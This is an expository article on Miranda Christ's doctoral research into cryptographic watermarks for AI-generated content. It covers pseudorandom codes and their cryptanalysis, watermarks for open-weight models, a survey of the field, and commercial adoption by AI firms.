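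*An early look at cryptographic watermarks for AI-generated content* (2025), a post by the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, describes tests of this approach using a way of running the model backwards that takes less computation. Across 1,000 prompts, this method recovered an average of 82% of the signs correctly. The team could tune the code to tolerate errors in 33% of bits, but only with checks so sparse that the code was no longer strongly pseudorandom. With plausibly secure settings, it tolerated errors in no more than 5%. The backward step alone gets about 18% of the signs wrong, so no setting in these tests was both secure and usable, even for unedited images.

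Cloudflare suggests several possible solutions. One is the backward step that Gunn, Zhao and Song used, which is more accurate but takes more computation. Another is a model with a larger starting grid, which would allow longer codewords. Some operators may also accept a watermark that passes statistical tests but lacks a cryptographic guarantee. Cloudflare concludes that the framework is right but that practical schemes will take time.

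In *Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that, at every practically feasible setting, the 2024 code is less secure than its designers claimed. They proposed better parameters, a change to the implementation and a new way of generating keys. They were still more hopeful about images than text. They calculate that 128-bit security for text would need codewords of more than 16 million bits, while they put the longest outputs of current language models at about 33,000 tokens.

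Wang and colleagues also tried the text watermark on a DeepSeek model and found too little entropy per token for the original decoder to work. Part of the difficulty comes from writing tokens in binary. If a token takes 17 bits to write but has only one bit of entropy, most of those 17 bits are nearly certain and carry hardly any signal. Mazor, Morgan and Pass, in *Can We Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?*, avoid this by embedding the code in whole tokens. Their scheme needs only a constant fraction of the tokens to have one bit of entropy each, whatever the size of the vocabulary. Their theorem applies to sufficiently long texts, so it doesn't remove the length problem.

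### Permuted codes

In 2024, Noah Golowich and Ankur Moitra built a code that tolerates insertions, deletions and substitutions even when an attacker chooses them. Each symbol in their alphabet stands for a position in an underlying binary code, so deleting one symbol doesn't change the positions the others stand for. But the alphabet must be very large, and every token needs enough entropy to select from it. Realistic text has only about one bit of entropy per word.

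Golowich and Moitra then joined Christ, Gunn and Daniel Wichs on *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (2025), which was accepted for STOC 2026. The paper presents a new design motivated by a weakness common to the earlier codes. All of them hide a pattern that involves only about log n positions, because errors would destroy a larger one. An attacker can search for so small a pattern in quasipolynomial time, roughly n^(log n) steps, which is more than any polynomial but far less than an exponential. In the most robust version of the image watermark, each check covers three bits, so an attacker can recover the key in about n³ steps.

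The new code starts with a Reed–Solomon code, whose codewords list the values of a low-degree polynomial at many points. The encoder uses the secret key to shuffle the positions and relabel the symbols separately at each position, then adds random noise. Any parity check in the underlying code involves at least n^c positions for some constant c, so there is no small pattern to find, and the earlier kind of search would take far longer. Someone with the key can undo the shuffling and use an ordinary Reed–Solomon decoder.

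To handle insertions and deletions, the encoder picks positions at random and writes each one in binary, followed by the symbol at that position. Because each piece includes its own position, an edit to one piece doesn't change what the others mean. This gives the first undetectable text watermark that tolerates a constant rate of adversarially chosen edits when the text has constant entropy per token.

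It also withstands an attacker who has the detection key and unlimited computing power, whereas anyone with the key to the 2024 code can remove its watermark with a few well-placed changes. Operators could therefore let others run the detector without making the watermark easier to remove. But the detection key is also the encoding key, so anyone who has it can forge the watermark.

The edit-tolerant construction relies on a new assumption, called the permuted codes conjecture, that these scrambled, noisy codewords look random. Christ and Gunn had suggested a binary version in 2024 as a heuristic, without strong evidence. Christ and colleagues now show that the conjecture follows from an earlier one about "permuted puzzles", which cryptographers had introduced for private database searches. They also prove that when the alphabet has constant size, a number of codewords proportional to log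 n is statistically close to random. This evidence is limited, since a real attacker may see far more codewords than that, and the construction uses a large alphabet that the theorem doesn't cover. They also show that if the encoder omits the shuffling, the relabelling or the noise, an attacker can distinguish the results from random strings for some codes.

It also tolerates little editing. For text with α bits of entropy per token, the edit rate it is guaranteed to survive is proportional to α⁷, apart from logarithmic factors, so halving the entropy cuts that rate by a factor of about 128. Unlike the 2024 code, this one has no public encoding key.

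Several papers from 2026 address that last gap. In *Public-Key Pseudorandom Codes from Distorted McEliece Assumptions* (2026), Dyseryn, Francati and Venturi built a binary code with public encoding that plausibly resists subexponential-time attacks and tolerates substitutions at any rate below 1/6. They found that applying Christ and Gunn's blueprint directly to their own variant of Reed–Solomon codes lets an attacker tell the public key from a random table, so they distort the key with a sparse matrix. Döttling and colleagues propose another public-key code with similar conjectured security. Each code rests on new assumptions of its own. *High-Rate Public-Key Pseudorandom Codes for Edit Errors* (2026) gives public-key codes that tolerate insertions and deletions, but only a vanishing fraction of them, chosen without seeing the key or codeword.

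In *Achieving Shannon Capacity for Computationally Bounded Errors*, Lu, Silbak and Wichs (2026) used pseudorandom codes to send messages at the highest rate Shannon's theory allows for random errors, even when an efficient attacker chooses the errors. *Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models* (2026) builds on the codes to make a new kind of watermark, and *Quantum Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (2026) extends the idea to quantum information.

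### What the codes can be built from

The 2023 watermark needed only one-way functions, but its successors need more specialised assumptions. Garg, Gunn and Wang (2025) helped explain why in *Black-Box Crypto is Useless for Pseudorandom Codes*. They proved that standard black-box constructions from almost any generic cryptographic tool, including public-key encryption, cannot give a pseudorandom code that tolerates a constant rate of random errors. A black-box construction uses a tool only through its inputs and outputs. Döttling, Müller and Rajasree obtained a similar result at about the same time.

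In a simple construction, the encoder writes many blocks, each a random string followed by a pseudorandom function of that string, and the detector looks for one intact block. If the blocks are short, the random strings repeat and reveal the pattern. If each half is 128 bits long and 5% of bits flip, only about one block in 500,000 survives intact. Garg and colleagues note that this approach works when the error rate shrinks towards zero as the security parameter grows, so their barrier begins exactly at constant error rates. The barrier does not rule out constructions based on problems with useful internal structure, such as LPN.

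Dehmel and Li (2026) proved another limit, on deletions, in *A Public-Key-Dependent Adversarial-Deletion Ceiling for Fixed-Alphabet Multi-Bit Pseudorandom Codes*. A binary code with public encoding and at least two possible messages can't withstand every attacker who deletes more than about 20.7% of the bits. The attack works because two long random bit strings almost always share a subsequence about 79% as long as either string. The attacker encodes a different message with the public key, then deletes bits from the target codeword until only the shared part is left, which could have come from either message. The limit doesn't apply to the STOC 2026 code, because its encoding key is secret and it carries only one message.

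The 2024 code still depends on LPN, whose hardness has less theoretical support than that of some related problems. Cryptographers have proved that random instances of learning with errors, a similar problem with larger numbers, are as hard to solve as the worst cases of certain lattice problems. *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN* (2026) notes that the known results of this type for LPN fall well short of what public-key encryption needs. Shiu's *Quantum Approaches to Learning Parity with Noise* (2026) explores a quantum method that is unlikely to find the secret directly but can produce new equations, which might help to shrink the problem step by step. *Hardness Amplification for (Sparse) LPN* (2026) notes that the known reductions don't rule out a quasipolynomial-time algorithm at the noise levels cryptographers use. Such an algorithm would break the version of the 2024 code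 that relies on LPN alone. The proof that also uses planted XOR would still hold, since it assumes only that LPN resists polynomial-time attackers.

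## Google, talks, teaching and the doctorate, 2024 to 2026

Christ lists four periods at Google: spring and summer 2024 as a student researcher, autumn 2024 as a research intern, and spring 2025 as a student researcher again. Mariana Raykova supervised all four, jointly with Jonathan Katz during the internship. Raykova joined Google in 2019 and works on secure computation, among other areas, which lets several parties compute a joint result without showing one another their data. According to Malkin, Raykova finished a doctorate at Columbia in 2012, co-advised by Malkin and Steven Bellovin, who later worked with Christ on the census study.

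Christ also made a research visit in spring 2023 to the Simons Institute, a centre for theoretical computer science at UC Berkeley, for a programme on meta-complexity, the study of how hard it is to determine how hard a problem is. In September 2024, Alon Rosen hosted Christ at Bocconi University in Milan.

### Watermarks for openly released models

Christ's earlier watermarks all depend on the sampling program, which the operator runs on its own servers. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters (the numbers set during training), users can run the model with an ordinary sampling program and get unwatermarked text with no loss of quality.

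*Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models*, Christ's paper on this problem with Gunn, Malkin and Raykova, came out in October 2024, during the Google internship. According to the paper, other researchers had already trained models on watermarked text, hoping the models would learn the pattern. The models did learn it, but the signal was much weaker than the original, and in one of those studies further training destroyed it.

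Christ and her co-authors put the watermark in the model's last layer. For each token in the vocabulary, this layer computes a score from the text so far and adds a fixed number, called a bias. Raising a token's bias by b multiplies its probability relative to any other token's by e^b, or about 1.65 when b is 0.5. To watermark the model, the developer draws a random number for each token from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation ε, and adds it to that token's bias. The list of these random numbers, Δ, is the secret key.

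This watermark can't be undetectable in the 2023 sense, because it favours the same tokens in every response, and a tester who knows the original model's probabilities would see the difference. Christ and colleagues wanted it to be unremovable, which they define through a game. A referee watermarks a model and gives it to an attacker, who returns an altered version. The attacker wins if this version has no watermark and its loss of quality is below a set limit. The watermark is unremovable if every efficient attacker wins with at most negligible probability.

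No watermark can meet this definition against an attacker who can train an equally good model alone, since that attacker can ignore the watermarked one. To prove their result, Christ and colleagues therefore assume that the attacker can't tell from the watermarked model in which direction the original lies. More exactly, they assume that, given the watermarked model, the attacker's beliefs about the original follow a normal distribution centred on the watermarked model.

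The proof treats the biases as a point in a space with n dimensions, one for each token in the vocabulary. If w is the list of original biases and c is the list under test, the detector's main check is whether

(c − w) · Δ ≥ τ ε² n,

where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results, and τ sets the threshold. An unaltered watermarked model scores about ε²n. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that is 50,000ε². A model whose biases someone had shifted by the same overall amount, but in unrelated directions, would score about zero, give or take 224ε².

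If the threshold is half the full score, an attacker who knew Δ could get below it by subtracting half of each added number. An attacker who doesn't know Δ has to guess which way to move the biases, and in so many dimensions almost every direction is nearly at right angles to Δ. To have a one-in-six chance of crossing the threshold, this attacker would have to move the biases about 112 times as far as the watermark did. Christ and colleagues prove that, in general, removing the watermark takes a change nearly √n times as large as the watermark, and they argue that a change that large ruins the model.

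The theorem's practical value depends on two assumptions. The first is that the attacker is uncertain about the original biases, so the theorem would not apply if the developer had previously released an unwatermarked version or if the biases were easy to guess. The second is that distance from the original biases measures loss of quality, which is only roughly true. For example, adding the same number to every bias can move the model a long way by this measure but leaves every token's probability unchanged.

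### Finding the mark in text

Christ and colleagues also built a detector that needs only the text, not the parameters. It adds up the numbers that the key assigns to each distinct token in the text. Watermarked text should contain more of the tokens whose biases went up, especially those that went up most. An earlier scheme by Zhao and colleagues also uses one fixed list of favoured tokens, but only counts how many appear. Weighting each token by how much its bias changed makes the signal easier to detect.

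With ε = 0.5 and a text of 150 different tokens, the total averages 0 with a standard deviation of about 6 if the text is unrelated to the key. In the ideal case for watermarked text, where the model picks each token from a large number of equally likely candidates, each token adds ε² = 0.25 on average, and the total is about 37. Real watermarked text has a lower total because words like "the" appear whatever their bias.

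The detector counts each token only once because of a problem that Christ and colleagues describe in their slides on undetectable watermarks. If "bagel" is on the favoured list, someone who writes about bagels too much might be falsely accused. Counting the word once fixes this within a single text. But someone who often writes on the same subject reuses many of the same words, so with a fixed list, one false alarm makes another more likely.

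The theorem about text covers only attackers who change the biases in the model's last layer. Christ and colleagues argue that this restriction should matter little, because someone who removed the watermark by altering the rest of the model could use the altered model to work out a suitable change to the biases. They leave a formal proof to future work. The theorem also does not cover changes to the finished text, such as translation, which replaces the tokens that the detector looks up.

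Christ and colleagues tested the method on OPT-6.7B and OPT-1.3B, two open models from 2022, using responses of about 300 tokens. Another model, Mistral-7B Instruct, graded the quality of the text out of 100 and gave the watermarked models scores similar to those of the originals. They then tried to remove the watermark by replacing tokens in the text and, separately, by perturbing the model's parameters. Perturbing the parameters was the stronger attack, but by the time it had reduced the detection rate to 50%, the quality score had fallen to 0.

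Perturbing the parameters is a poor way to remove this watermark, at least from small models. The result is weaker evidence about retraining, which many users do to adapt an open model to their own purposes, because retraining moves the parameters in directions that keep the text good. Christ and colleagues describe the scheme as the first for open models. It is best read as an early result, and Christ still lists it as a preprint.

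### A survey of the field

Christ also co-wrote *SoK: Watermarking for AI-Generated Content* with thirteen other researchers. The survey, presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2025, reviews more than 100 papers on watermarks for text, images, audio and video. Xuandong Zhao is the first author and Dawn Song the last, and the others include researchers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

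Christ and colleagues compare watermarking with two alternatives. A company could keep a searchable record of everything its model produces, but this would take a great deal of storage, could expose private conversations, and couldn't cover open models, which run on other people's computers. The other alternative, a classifier that detects signs of machine writing, needs no cooperation from the model's developer, but OpenAI withdrew its own because it was too inaccurate. According to the survey, classifiers' reported error rates are no better than about one in a thousand, measured on limited datasets. At that rate, a university that checked 100,000 honest essays would wrongly flag about 100. A watermark's false positive rate can be calculated, so the operator can set it much lower.

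The survey names five uses for watermarks: tracing misinformation, spotting scams, discouraging cheating in schools, keeping generated text out of training data, and showing whether a particular model produced something. It describes watermarking as "not a silver bullet" for any of them.

Some of the five uses are more promising than others, mainly because people have less to gain from removing the mark. A developer who filters generated text out of training data has no opponent, since most people who post such text online don't care whether a crawler recognises it. A student with a deadline has a reason to remove the mark but may not take the trouble. People running a disinformation campaign have the motive and the means to remove it, and they can also switch to a model without a watermark. The survey partly acknowledges this, saying that readers could tell human writing from AI writing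 if all AI content carried a flag. As long as some doesn't, a missing watermark is very weak evidence that a person wrote the text, although finding one is strong evidence that a model did.

The EU's AI Act requires providers to mark generated content in a machine-readable format, and a recital mentions watermarks and cryptographic methods as ways to do it. A California law requires detection tools for images, video and audio, but not for text. The fourteen authors find the legal texts vague and want legislators to consider what current watermarks can and can't do.

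### Christ's public case for watermarking

Christ and colleagues give much the same reasons for watermarking in their slides on the 2023 scheme, and add "pressure from the US government". They say plainly that a user can always avoid a watermark by writing the text without help, and joke that the attacker may know how to speak coherently, like "a high school student". The open-model paper addresses the same difficulty formally through its assumption about the attacker's knowledge.

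The slides also raise, but do not answer, the question of whether an email is AI-generated if someone asks ChatGPT to correct its grammar or make it more formal. The 2023 scheme needs entropy, which depends on how much freedom the model has in choosing words. A model that corrects grammar has few real choices, so the corrected email would carry almost no signal. A thorough rewrite gives the model much more freedom and would be easier to detect. This distinction is close to the one many readers would make, although the scheme was not designed to match it.

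In a talk at MIT, hosted by Henry Corrigan-Gibbs, Christ emphasized the mathematics. Christ's abstract for *Ideal Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes with Applications to Watermarking Generative AI* begins with the growing need to identify AI-generated content and presents pseudorandom codes as "a powerful new framework" for doing so. Christ also points to the "flurry" of work by others that followed, some of it on putting the codes into practice.

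In August 2025, Christ discussed watermarking for more than an hour with Anna Rose and Tarun Chitra on *How ZK inspired AI Watermarking with Miranda Christ* (2025), an episode of the Zero Knowledge podcast for people who work on cryptographic proofs. The show notes compare the properties of watermarks with those of zero-knowledge proofs, and the parallel is close. In a proof system, completeness means that the checker accepts true statements, and soundness means that it almost never accepts false ones. Like undetectability, the zero-knowledge property means that an observer can't tell two things apart, in this case a real conversation with the prover and a simulated one. Zero Knowledge also describes watermarking as requiring little computation because it changes only the sampling and not the model's parameters. That is true of the 2023 scheme and the pseudorandom codes, but the open-model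 watermark changes the parameters and leaves the sampling alone.

### Watermarks in commercial use

In August 2026, Aaronson wrote in *Anthropic's LLM watermarking* that Anthropic had started to watermark the output of its Claude models, apparently to comply with EU rules. Its method derives from SynthID, which Google DeepMind uses in its Gemini models, and SynthID derives from the scheme that Aaronson worked out at OpenAI in 2022. Aaronson credits Christ, Gunn and Zamir with a scheme that improves substantially on his because it achieves true cryptographic indistinguishability.

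OpenAI had implemented and tested Aaronson's scheme years earlier, but its leaders decided not to use it. According to Aaronson, they worried mostly that customers would dislike watermarking and switch to a competitor that didn't do it. A legal requirement that applies to every provider removes much of that worry.

After Anthropic's announcement, the technology blogger John Gruber revived an old objection, that a watermark must make the prose worse because it changes which words the model picks. Aaronson replied that the model was already picking words at random, and that a user can't tell pseudorandom choices from truly random ones. The second claim is a theorem for the 2023 scheme. Aaronson's own scheme lacks that guarantee, but an ordinary user would be unlikely to notice its repetitions, so Gruber's complaint is weak against either scheme. It is stronger against watermarks that shift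 the model's word probabilities, such as the open-model watermark.

Aaronson agrees with a different criticism, that people can remove these watermarks with a little extra work, such as translating or paraphrasing the text. One possible remedy is to mark the underlying ideas instead of the words. In an earlier lecture, Aaronson named Christ, Gunn, Zamir and Boaz Barak as theorists working on watermarks of this kind. By August 2026, he thought some recent methods seemed to work, though without theoretical guarantees. Barak and others have shown that, under plausible assumptions, no watermark can withstand every attacker.

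Google tightly restricts who can check text for SynthID, which makes it of little use to teachers. Anthropic has said that anyone will be able to check for its watermark, but Stellman (2026) reported on 20 November, in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*, that most people still couldn't. Attackers can also experiment on a public detector, and Christ and her co-authors designed ideal pseudorandom codes for that situation.

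### The doctorate

Christ's home page lists a forthcoming paper with Reichman and Shafer on interactive proofs, in which a checker with limited resources verifies a claim by questioning a more powerful prover. The claims in this paper concern strategies in games and in bandit problems, where a player must learn by trial which of several options gives the best reward.

Christ completed the doctorate in 2026 with the thesis *Cryptographic Watermarks for AI-Generated Content*. Malkin lists Christ among former doctoral students on a page last updated in June 2026, but gives no later position.
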